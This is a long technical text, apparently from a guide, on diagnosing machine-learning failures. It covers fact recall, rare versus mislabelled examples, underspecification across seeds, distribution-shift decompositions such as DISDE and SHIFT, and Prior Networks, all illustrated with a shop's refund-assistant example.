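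Adding the counts to the model's probability raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but those results varied a lot between runs. The counts are an imperfect signal partly because a match doesn't have to contain the answer. For example, thousands of pages mention the Communist Manifesto without naming its authors.

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original article up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as "encoded" if most of the model's attempts to supply it were correct. They counted it as "known" only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a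 model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but not when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

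Reasoning before answering helped models built for reasoning recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

A failure to recall is still a training gap, because the answer was available and the model doesn't give it. But adding more documents that state the fact may not help much. Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the later stages of training or letting the model reason for longer.

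### Rare examples and wrong labels

Suppose the shop had found five gift-card tickets, four labelled "no" and one labelled "yes". The "yes" may be a valid exception, perhaps for a card that never worked, or it may be a clerk's slip. The shop would need to collect more examples like it if it is an exception, or correct the label if it is a slip. The two look alike during training because the model gives the label a low probability in both cases.

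*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to separate rare training images from randomly labelled ones. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, with a fifth of the training images rare and another fifth randomly labelled. As ordinary training went on, the probabilities the network gave to the labels in these two groups overlapped more and more, until they no longer distinguished the groups.

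The researchers then trained the network on flipped and shifted versions of whichever 20% of images currently had the lowest probabilities. This gave it more chances to learn the rare images, and their probabilities rose. The mislabelled images stayed near the bottom, since a flipped horse labelled "donkey" is no easier to learn than the original. In one version of the experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.7% to 83.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 54.3% when every image was varied and 48.8% when only the hard ones were, although the targeted method still separated the groups best.

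Random wrong labels are an easy test, though. People are more likely to label a car as a truck than as a dog. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared 13 methods for finding difficult training examples, using eight kinds of difficulty and more than 14,000 experimental setups. Random wrong labels were much easier to detect than plausible ones or rare but valid images. Methods that follow the model's confidence during training did best overall, and most methods got worse as the share of difficult examples grew.

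Seedat and colleagues point out that none of these scores shows which kind of difficulty a data set contains. The scores can shortlist tickets, but someone who knows the refund rules still has to read them.

### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

With a language model, the shop can test this quickly without retraining. It can add "We never refund gift cards" to the prompt and run the gift-card ticket again several times. As in the test for ambiguity, it should also try an irrelevant addition, here an unrelated rule of about the same length.

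If the assistant corrects its error only when given the gift-card rule, it can apply the rule, but training either didn't supply it or didn't make the assistant recall it. To find out which, the shop can use the method of Calderon and colleagues and give the model its policy page up to the sentence about gift cards. A model that completes the sentence correctly has stored the rule. If the assistant keeps approving refunds even when given the rule, the objective or the model itself is a more likely cause.

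This test also corrects answers that are wrong because the model's knowledge is outdated. Adding "Returns are accepted within 14 days" would correct the answer about the coat, although that error is due to world shift. A corrected answer shows that the model lacked a usable fact, but you need the fact's date to tell whether training could have supplied it.

### Comparing targeted examples with ordinary ones

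The most direct test for a missing case is to add examples of it and see whether they help more than the same number of ordinary examples. For the gift cards, the shop would do the following:

1. Collect gift-card tickets with the answers that were right in January, and set some aside for testing.
2. Continue training one copy of the assistant on, say, 100 of the others.
3. Continue training a second copy on 100 tickets drawn at random from the usual source, with the same settings.
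4. Test both copies on the gift-card tickets set aside and on ordinary tickets, and repeat everything with several random seeds.

The second copy is necessary because any further training can change a model. If only the gift-card examples reduce gift-card errors, the case was missing or too rare. If both sets help about equally, the assistant probably needed more training in general. If neither helps, the team should look at the labels, the objective and the model.

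Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, ran an early version of this experiment, without the ordinary examples for comparison. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The models did much worse on some sentences that other researchers had altered to cause errors, for instance by adding "and true is true".

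After training on just 100 altered examples, one model closed more than 90% of the gap on two of these challenges and did as well as before on the original test. They made up less than 0.03% of the original training set's size, so another 100 ordinary examples would hardly have mattered. On sentences with spelling mistakes, targeted examples barely helped. Giving the model access to individual letters didn't change this, which suggests that the weakness wasn't just in how it represented words.

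On a challenge about numbers, the same model closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its performance on the original test fell substantially. It probably hadn't learned arithmetic. A program with three simple rules could score over 80% on the challenge, because 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the label "neutral". For the same reason, the shop's test tickets should be worded differently from the ones it trains on, and should include some gift-card questions whose answer is "yes", such as whether a card can pay for shoes. Otherwise the assistant could pass by saying "no" whenever a ticket contains the word "gift".

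*EvalTree* (2025) compares training data aimed at a model's weaknesses with ordinary data. It sorts test questions into a tree of skills and finds the branches where a language model does badly. The researchers generated training examples aimed at those weaknesses, and an equal number from a general description of the benchmark. The model trained on the targeted examples did significantly better.

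Even if targeted examples fix the error, the facts may still have been in the original training data, because a few examples may help a model recall what it has already stored.

### Why ordinary data may not help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data from the usual source can close a gap, although one observation from elsewhere would. The proof uses an example with two regions, which we can call ordinary goods and gift cards. A fair coin toss sets the gift-card rule, so "refund" and "don't refund" are equally likely. All the training tickets concern ordinary goods, and their answers don't depend on the gift-card rule, so even a million of them leave the odds at 50–50. A single labelled gift-card ticket would reveal the rule.

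Here the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that disappears with more data, contradicts the standard measure of it. The measure classes all the uncertainty about the gift card as epistemic, because a person who knows the rule has none. But that uncertainty never shrinks as training data accumulate, so under the definition it must be aleatoric.

Young resolves this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different source of data can remove. Many systems for choosing new training data assume that more samples from the usual source will help. Such a system could respond to uncertainty about gift cards by labeling thousands of shoe tickets. This is a problem for the objection, which Young considers, that most people use "epistemic" to mean "removable by some data, from somewhere".

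Real labels contain mistakes, so suppose that 10% of gift-card labels are wrong. Before anyone sees a gift-card ticket, the uncertainty about the next label is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Even someone who knew the rule couldn't predict the mistakes, which account for 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.368 nats is removable. After k labelled gift-card tickets, the removable part is at most

(2√(0.1 × 0.9))ᵏ = 0.6ᵏ

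For ten tickets, that is 0.006 nats.

Suppose gift cards do appear in the usual source, but only in one ticket in 1,000. Young proves that at least a quarter of the removable uncertainty, 0.092 nats, remains after 780 tickets. That bound is cautious. There is a 46% chance that 780 tickets include no gift cards, and direct calculation shows that about 64% of the uncertainty remains on average.

| Tickets added | Gift-card tickets expected among them | Removable uncertainty left, in nats |
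|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.368 |
| 10 from the usual source | 0.01 | 0.366 |
| 780 from the usual source | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 10 about gift cards | 10 | 0.0008 |

Ordinary data are usually more informative than in this example. The shop's rule for phone vouchers might give a clue about gift cards, in which case other tickets would help a little. But if only the rare tickets are useful, halving their frequency doubles the number of ordinary tickets needed.

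Ordinary data can even increase the removable uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points increased from 2 to 32. The extra points sharpened the prediction under each of two possible rules without showing which rule was right, so the two predictions became easier to tell apart.

### Why an ensemble can miss the gap

The members of an ensemble can agree about a case none of them learned, so low disagreement doesn't rule out a training gap. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the noisy example, with a new coin toss for the rule each time. The removable uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the disagreement between members fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. It fell because training moved all the networks toward 50%, the best forecast without any gift-card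 tickets.

When all members of an ensemble train on the same data, how much they disagree on an unfamiliar input can depend on their random starting values. Young shows that in a linear model with more adjustable settings than training examples, doubling the spread of those values quadruples the variance of the predictions on such an input. The members can therefore disagree too much or too little. Strong disagreement is a reason to look for a training gap, but agreement doesn't rule one out, whether the members are small classifiers or adapted copies of a language model.

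### Retraining with different seeds

Comparing retrained models is more useful for finding underspecification. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of

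β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission per day and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2. So does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. The early case counts fit both equally well, but in the first epidemic about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. The starting values determine which solution the fitting procedure finds.

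To test for this, the team retrains the model several times, changing only the random seed. It checks that the versions do about equally well on ordinary test data, then compares them on a stress test, a set of cases chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers and with BERT, a 2018 language model. The ± figures below are standard deviations between retrained models.

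| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% ± 0.1 correct | 19.7% ± 2.4 correct on pixelated images |
| 30 larger BiT image classifiers | 86.2% ± 0.1 correct | 46.2% ± 1.9 correct on images with altered contrast |
| 100 BERT models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics for occupations from 0.26 to 0.51 |

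The BERT models were almost equally accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes, such as linking "she" to "nurse". For most of the stress tests, accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted which model would do best.

The same study found similar differences in medical models. Ten versions of an eye disease classifier varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts kidney injury had similar scores on ordinary records. When the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Some versions relied more than others on when and how doctors order tests, which can differ between hospitals.

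If all the retrained models make the same mistake, the seed is not the cause. The training data or objective may favour the mistake, or the model may be too limited to avoid it. Their agreement doesn't rule out underspecification, because changing the seed reaches only some of the possible solutions. On a small stress test, chance alone can also make the models' scores differ. With 100 cases and 80% accuracy, independent errors would give the scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. In a skin-disease classifier, sampling noise could largely explain the extra variation for one skin type but probably not for another.

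Later work supports looking at individual cases as well as averages. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of cases, the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy. The refund assistant's team should therefore compare the answers to each gift-card ticket.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 complete training runs of language models, ten for each of five sizes. Training was largely consistent between seeds, but some runs were outliers. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to today's leading models, which cost too much to retrain many times. A team that adapts an existing model can usually afford to repeat only the adaptation, and would miss differences that come from the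 original training. D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT's original seed mattered too.

Underspecification is sometimes easy to fix, because one of the equally accurate models may already behave correctly. The team can use a stress test to choose that model, or remove an input that a model shouldn't rely on. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamps from the kidney model's inputs, the model did just as well on ordinary records.

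### Auditing what training rewards

The team should take a sample of failing cases and calculate how the training objective would score the right answer and the model's answer in each. Suppose the shop trained its assistant to earn high customer ratings, and customers give an average of 4.6 stars after a "yes" and 2.1 after a "no". Approving a gift-card refund then scores higher than refusing it, and training on more gift-card tickets won't help unless the scoring changes.

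The labels need a similar check. Clerks can relabel the training examples most like the failing cases, using January's rules and without seeing the old labels. If the old labels are wrong and the assistant repeats them, it learned the error from its training data.

A model can learn a shortcut even when its training labels are correct. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so using them improved the classifier's score. But a classifier meant to help doctors decide which spots are suspicious has to work on spots that nobody has marked. Models trained with different seeds would all tend to learn such a shortcut. The team can detect it by removing the mark from a picture and checking whether the prediction changes.

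An audit that finds no mistakes in the training text doesn't rule out the objective as a cause of errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the objective used in the first stage of language-model training would lead to errors even if the text contained none. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect tell valid statements from invalid ones. It can't do this reliably for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people it has rarely read about. But the objective still trains it to assign probabilities to possible answers, so it will produce some wrong ones.

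### Trying a larger model

Some models, like trigram models, can't represent the right answer however much data they get. The team can first check whether the model gets its own training examples right. If the assistant still fails on gift-card tickets it has trained on many times with correct labels, it may be too limited, or training may have stopped too soon. The team can then train a larger or more flexible model on the same data, with several seeds for each size. If only the larger model learns those tickets and also handles new ones, size was probably the problem.

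In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. Google also trained the larger models on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. As that share fell, more of the remaining errors came from facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall, so an even larger model might not help much with those. Underspecification can also persist in larger models. The BiT classifiers were larger than the ResNet-50s and trained on far more images, but their results on altered images still depended on the seed.

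Sending the failing tickets to a bigger model from another company is quick, but it doesn't show why the team's own model failed, because the other model has different training data, a different objective and perhaps a later cutoff date. If it answers correctly, the team has only found a possible replacement.

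## Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

Each test so far explains one kind of error. A team often knows only the overall change, for example that its model was wrong on 7% of cases at launch and is wrong on 26.5% now. Several causes may be acting at once, and the team needs to know how much each contributes before it decides what to repair first. Methods for dividing the increase among its causes need labelled cases from both periods, meaning the reference data and a recent sample.

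### How DISDE works

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced one such method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It estimates how much of a change in error comes from input shift and how much from relationship shift. To measure the effect of relationship shift, it must compare the model's errors on the same inputs before and after, so it works only for inputs that occur in both periods. For example, if a shop had no tents in January, nobody knows how often its assistant would have been wrong about them that month.

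DISDE therefore makes this comparison on a shared distribution, an artificial mix that gives the most weight to inputs common in both periods. If p(x) is how common an input was before and q(x) is how common it is now, its share of the mix is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input that is missing from either period gets no weight.

In an invented example, a model receives inputs from three groups. Group A has become rarer. Group B is as common as before, but the model now makes more errors on it. Group C is new.

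| Group | Share before | Share now | Share of the shared mix | Error rate before | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Unknown | 0.50 |

The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2 for B. These values are equal, so the shared mix is half A and half B. DISDE then calculates four average error rates, each of which differs from the one before it in either the mix of inputs or the error rates used.

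| Mix of inputs | Error rates | Average error | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.070 | | |
| Shared | Old | 0.075 | 0.005 | Harder familiar inputs |
| Shared | New | 0.150 | 0.075 | Relationship shift |
| New | New | 0.265 | 0.115 | New or rare inputs |

The three increases add up to 0.195, the whole rise in error. The term for harder familiar inputs is small because B was only a little harder than A to begin with and makes up only slightly more of the shared mix than of the old one. The relationship-shift term comes entirely from B, and most of the term for new or rare inputs comes from C.

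In practice, the inputs don't arrive sorted into groups, and nobody can collect cases from an artificial mix. DISDE instead reweights the real cases with a domain classifier, using the weights Liu and colleagues borrowed for their census study. An old case, for example, counts in proportion to the probability the classifier gives it of being new. With equal numbers of old and new cases, a perfect domain classifier would give an A case a one-in-three chance of being new. In a sample of 1,000 old cases, the 600 from A would then count as 200, and the 400 from B would also count as 200, which again makes the mix half and half.

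The terms can differ from the gains a team would get from repairs. Restoring B's old error rate would reduce today's error by 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06, rather than 0.075, because B makes up 40% of today's inputs but half of the shared mix. Similarly, the 0.115 for new or rare inputs includes 0.01 that is unrelated to C and arises because B now outnumbers A, while the shared mix has equal amounts of both.

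The choice of shared mix also affects the result. One alternative that Cai and colleagues consider takes the smaller of p(x) and q(x) for each input, which would put the relationship shift in this example at 0.086. Another keeps only inputs whose frequency hasn't changed by more than a chosen factor. A strict limit would exclude A, which has become half as common, and the relationship-shift term would double to 0.15. In the researchers' tests, the original definition and the first alternative gave similar results, but they advise against the second alternative because its result depends so much on the limit.

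The researchers use the bootstrap to get confidence intervals. They draw 500 new samples from their data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculate the terms for each one. The spread of the results shows how far each term could be off by chance. They prove that a variant using random halves of the data gives valid intervals, but they recommend the ordinary bootstrap because it is simpler and gave similar results. The proof assumes that every kind of input can occur in both periods, which is not true for group C.

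### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had partly created themselves, so they knew what results it should give. In three tests, a model used US census data to predict whether a person had a job. Two more tests used satellite images. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost, with its bootstrap standard error.

| Test | Harder familiar inputs | Relationship shift | New or rare inputs |
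|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Trained only on people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |
| Satellite images, ordinary network | 2.8 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |
| Satellite images, network trained to ignore the shift | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |

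For the Maryland test, the researchers left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so two people with the same inputs could have different chances of having a job. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to relationship shift. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

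In the age tests, the relationship between inputs and outcomes didn't change. When the training data contained nobody over 25, DISDE attributed nearly all of the loss in accuracy to new or rare inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but underrepresented them, the researchers gave them more weight in training, which required no new data, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%.

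These results show that DISDE can distinguish input shift from relationship shift when the answer is known. They are weaker evidence that it leads to the best repair, because the researchers report only the repair that suited each diagnosis. For example, nobody tried reweighting in Maryland. The age tests also show that the two input-shift terms are hard to separate. Even when the training data contained older people, the term for new or rare inputs was more than twice as large as the term for harder familiar inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these terms can be somewhat arbitrary. A team choosing between reweighting old data and collecting more should therefore count how many relevant cases it already has.

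The satellite models classified land use. They were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 and later, with a different mix of regions. The ordinary network lost about 7 points of accuracy, all from input shift. Domain-adversarial training, or DANN, is meant to prevent this by training a network to produce features that a classifier can't use to distinguish old images from new ones. But the DANN network did no better than the ordinary one on the new images.

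To find out why, the researchers ran DISDE on each network's features instead of on the images. DANN had reduced the two input-shift terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the relationship-shift term had risen from zero to 5.3. This can happen if, for example, the network gives similar features to an old image and a new one that show different kinds of land use, so that the same features have different right answers in the two periods. Both networks were given the same images with the same labels, so the difference between them can't be due to a change in the world. It came from DANN's training, which had turned an input shift into a relationship shift.

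### How the terms match the three failure types

The terms in DISDE correspond only roughly to ambiguity, world shift and training gaps.

| DISDE term | Usual meaning | What else it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | Input shift | Errors due to old ambiguity or old training gaps, which now count for more |
| Relationship shift | Relationship shift | A missing feature, new labelling habits, or features that merge different cases |
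| New or rare inputs | Input shift | Training gaps, if such inputs already existed at training time |
| No term | Ambiguity and training gaps that cause as many errors as before | |

DISDE measures a change in accuracy, so ambiguity that hasn't changed since launch cancels out. If the model gets 5% of group A wrong because those inputs lack a detail, and it did so at launch too, subtracting the old error from the new one removes those errors. A training gap that affects the same share of cases in both periods also cancels out. DISDE therefore explains none of the 7% error the model started with, and it has no fall to explain if a model was always equally bad.

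DISDE counts errors from increased ambiguity as relationship shift. For example, after the refund assistant's shop changed its policy, the assistant made more errors on undated tickets, and DISDE would count these extra errors as relationship shift. Retraining wouldn't help much with these tickets, since they still lack a date.

A missing feature can have the same effect even if no rule has changed, as education did in Maryland. The English-proficiency column that helped with the move from California to Puerto Rico is a similar case. Liu and colleagues also tried that column on a model moved from California to South Dakota but found no significant improvement, even though relationship shift accounted for 65% of the 9.9-point fall. A large relationship-shift term is a reason to look for a missing feature, but it doesn't show whether one is missing or which one it is.

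The term for new or rare inputs includes both world shift and training gaps. Group C could be the shop's gift cards (a training gap) or its tents (world shift). DISDE can't distinguish these cases from the samples, so someone still has to apply the dating rule.

DISDE is also limited to comparing two datasets at a time, and some inputs must occur in both. It works for measures that average an error over cases, such as accuracy, but not for the F1 score. Researchers can run it with the open-source package WhyShift, as *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) did for a model that makes predictions from tables.

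### Finding the groups that lost the most

An average can hide large differences between groups. In the example above, the model is as accurate as before on group A, but its error rate on group B has more than doubled. Knowing which group is affected can also make new labels more useful. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data of five kinds of model. The cases helped more when they came from the group where the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed most than when they were drawn at random.

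*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that searches for groups in which a model's errors have risen, and then for the variables behind the change. Before SHIFT runs, someone who knows the field chooses the smallest group worth finding, say 5% of cases, and the smallest rise in errors worth acting on.

SHIFT then splits the labelled data in two. It uses the first part to train models that estimate how likely the deployed model was to be wrong about each input before, and how likely it is to be wrong now. The inputs whose estimated error has risen by more than the chosen amount form a candidate group for relationship shift. SHIFT uses the second part to test whether errors in that group rose by that much. The test needs separate data because a search through enough groups will find one that did badly by chance. SHIFT searches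 separately for groups affected by input shift.

If SHIFT finds an affected group, it estimates, for each variable or set of variables, how much errors would have risen if only that part of the data had changed. It then tests whether errors in any sufficiently large group rose clearly more than this. If they didn't, SHIFT flags the variable or set as a possible explanation for people to check. A flag means only that the test failed to rule out that explanation, so with little data SHIFT may flag variables that explain nothing.

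SHIFT considers only groups that are large enough in both periods, so in the example it could find B but not C, even though C may be the more urgent problem.

The researchers simulated shifts that affected a single group, with 8,000 cases from each period. SHIFT detected a relationship shift in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether data sets differ. It detected an input shift in 94% of trials, compared with 0% and 46% for the other tests. Because SHIFT missed the relationship shift in 44% of trials, a negative result doesn't show that every group is unaffected.

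The researchers also used SHIFT on a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained the model on census data from Nebraska and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. SHIFT detected both kinds of shift. In one group, about half of the Louisiana data, accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and demographic variables could explain the change. Liu and colleagues studied the same move from Nebraska to Louisiana with a different model and attributed 62% of the fall in accuracy to relationship shift.

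Singh and colleagues then compared a general repair, which retrained the model for everyone on all variables, with a targeted repair, which updated it only for the group and the demographic variables SHIFT had found. They measured performance by AUROC.

| Model | Everyone in Louisiana | Group the move harmed | Group the general repair harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.59 | |
| General repair | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
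| Targeted repair | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit came from retraining of either kind. The targeted repair's main advantage was for the group in the last column, where the general repair had made the model worse than guessing. The 95% confidence intervals for that group are very wide (0.25 to 0.59 for the general repair and 0.47 to 0.84 for the targeted one), so the group seems to have been small. The result is still a good reason to check every large group after a repair, including those that had no problem before.

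Another study looked at a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. When the model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits more strongly than any other variable, for both input shift and relationship shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant fall due to input shift.

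So a pipeline fault caused at least part of what looked like a change in the patients. Singh and colleagues point out that when the same variable explains both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. This is a useful warning sign that DISDE's three totals could not have provided, because they don't identify variables.

### Shapley values and what they require

When several things change together, the effect of each can depend on which one you consider first. Suppose group C had never appeared, and the mix of A and B had gone from 60–40 to 30–70. With the same error rates, the average error would rise by 0.12, from 0.07 to 0.19.

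| Order of the changes | Effect of the new mix | Effect of the new relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| Relationship first | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Average | 0.0375 | 0.0825 |

The new mix lowers accuracy more if the relationship has already changed, because the group that gains cases then has a 25% error rate instead of 10%. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, is a factor's average effect over all possible orders of making the changes. The values always add up to the total change, and a factor that didn't change gets zero.

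*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a change in performance among more specific causes than DISDE does, such as a change in patients' ages or in how blood pressure depends on age. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each variable has a mechanism that determines it from its causes. The method reweights old cases with domain classifiers to estimate how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Each mechanism's share of the change in performance is its Shapley value, the average effect of changing that mechanism over all the orders in which the mechanisms could be changed. With many mechanisms there are too many combinations to try, so the method approximates the Shapley values.

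To use the method, the team must know the causal graph and have data on every variable in it. The mechanisms must be able to change independently of one another. Every value that a mechanism produces now must also have been possible before, because reweighting old cases cannot create new kinds of cases. Group C would break this last condition. DISDE avoids the problem by giving such cases a separate term.

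An invented example shows why the direction of the arrows matters. A clinic's model predicts from a patient's cough whether the patient has flu. Flu causes coughs in 80% of those who have it, and 20% of other patients cough too. During an outbreak, the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%. More patients now cough, and the chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31% to 63%. DISDE would see both an input shift and a relationship shift. In fact only one mechanism has changed, namely how common flu is, and a method with the correct graph would attribute everything to that. (DISDE could reach the same conclusion if the team ran it on the diagnosis instead of the cough, an option that Cai and colleagues describe.)

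If someone drew the arrow from cough to flu, the Shapley method would divide the change between two mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of result when they reversed the arrow in a simulation. They note that data alone generally can't show which way an arrow should point, so the graph has to come from people who understand the subject.

The results can be useful if the graph is reasonable. The researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States to predict who would die, then used it in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should explain part of the rise in error. Using only 250 Southern patients, the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to the change in age. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data, which cut the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked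 better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both datasets combined, probably because there were so few Southern patients.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. A model can score worse because the scans look different or because another annotator draws the outlines differently. When only the annotator was meant to change, the method attributed a loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the scans. When the centre changed, it attributed 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to annotation.

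The larger figure was for the correct cause both times, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations (8.9 and 9.1) larger than the averages. The researchers say the method still needs testing on artificial data where the true contributions are known. Their first experiment also shows that a large relationship-shift term may come from the annotators, because another annotator's outlines change the score even when the patients are the same.

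Some methods need less causal knowledge. The one in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) only requires the team to separate background variables, such as age and sex, from the rest, such as diagnoses. It first divides the change in error among shifts in the background variables, in the other variables and in the right answers. It then estimates how important each of the other variables is, with confidence intervals. Without a full causal graph, the method has to assume how a change in one variable would affect the others, and its results depend on that assumption. Economists have long used a similar approach, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups.

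All of these methods need labels for recent cases. If these arrive late, a team can at least look for the source of a change in the model's predictions. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to divide a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the size of particular groups. In one test, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases from that month. An increase in cases with normal-looking nucleoli, small structures inside the cell nucleus, explained most of the difference.

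However, a change in predictions may be correct if the later patients had fewer malignant tumours. A pure relationship shift, such as the shop's new return period, does not change the predictions, so ShapShift would have no change to explain.

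## Whether uncertainty scores or the model itself can name the cause

The tests described so far need experts, dated records, new labels or extra training runs. Reading the cause from the model's uncertainty scores, or asking a language model why it is unsure, would take much less work. Researchers have tried both. The results can help a team decide which cases to look at first, but they are rarely enough to show why the model got a particular case wrong.

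### Prior Networks

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Malinin and Gales tried to separate three kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from inputs that fit more than one answer, distributional uncertainty comes from inputs unlike the training data, and model uncertainty is about which parameter values are right for the network.

An ordinary classifier outputs a single set of probabilities. If it gives "yes" 50%, it may have learned that such cases split evenly, or it may never have seen anything like them. A Prior Network instead outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which covers a range of possible probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, two positive numbers define this distribution, a for "yes" and b for "no". The average probability of "yes" is a / (a + b), and the possible probabilities cluster more tightly around that average as a + b grows. The two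 numbers work much like counts of past cases, so values of 50 and 50 suggest a well-known even split, while 1 and 1 make every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

With three possible answers, the range is easier to picture as a triangle with one answer at each corner. A clear input should give a tight cluster near a corner, an ambiguous input should give a tight cluster in the middle, and an unfamiliar input should give an even spread over the whole triangle.

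The entropy splits in the same way as for an ensemble, with the range of probabilities taking the place of the separate models:

H(E[μ]) = E[H(μ)] + I(y; μ)

Here μ is a possible set of probabilities and y is the answer. The left side is the entropy of the average probabilities. On the right, the average entropy measures data uncertainty, and the mutual information measures how much the possible probabilities differ, which Malinin and Gales interpret as distributional uncertainty. For three invented inputs, the results in bits are:

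| Input | a and b | Total entropy | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
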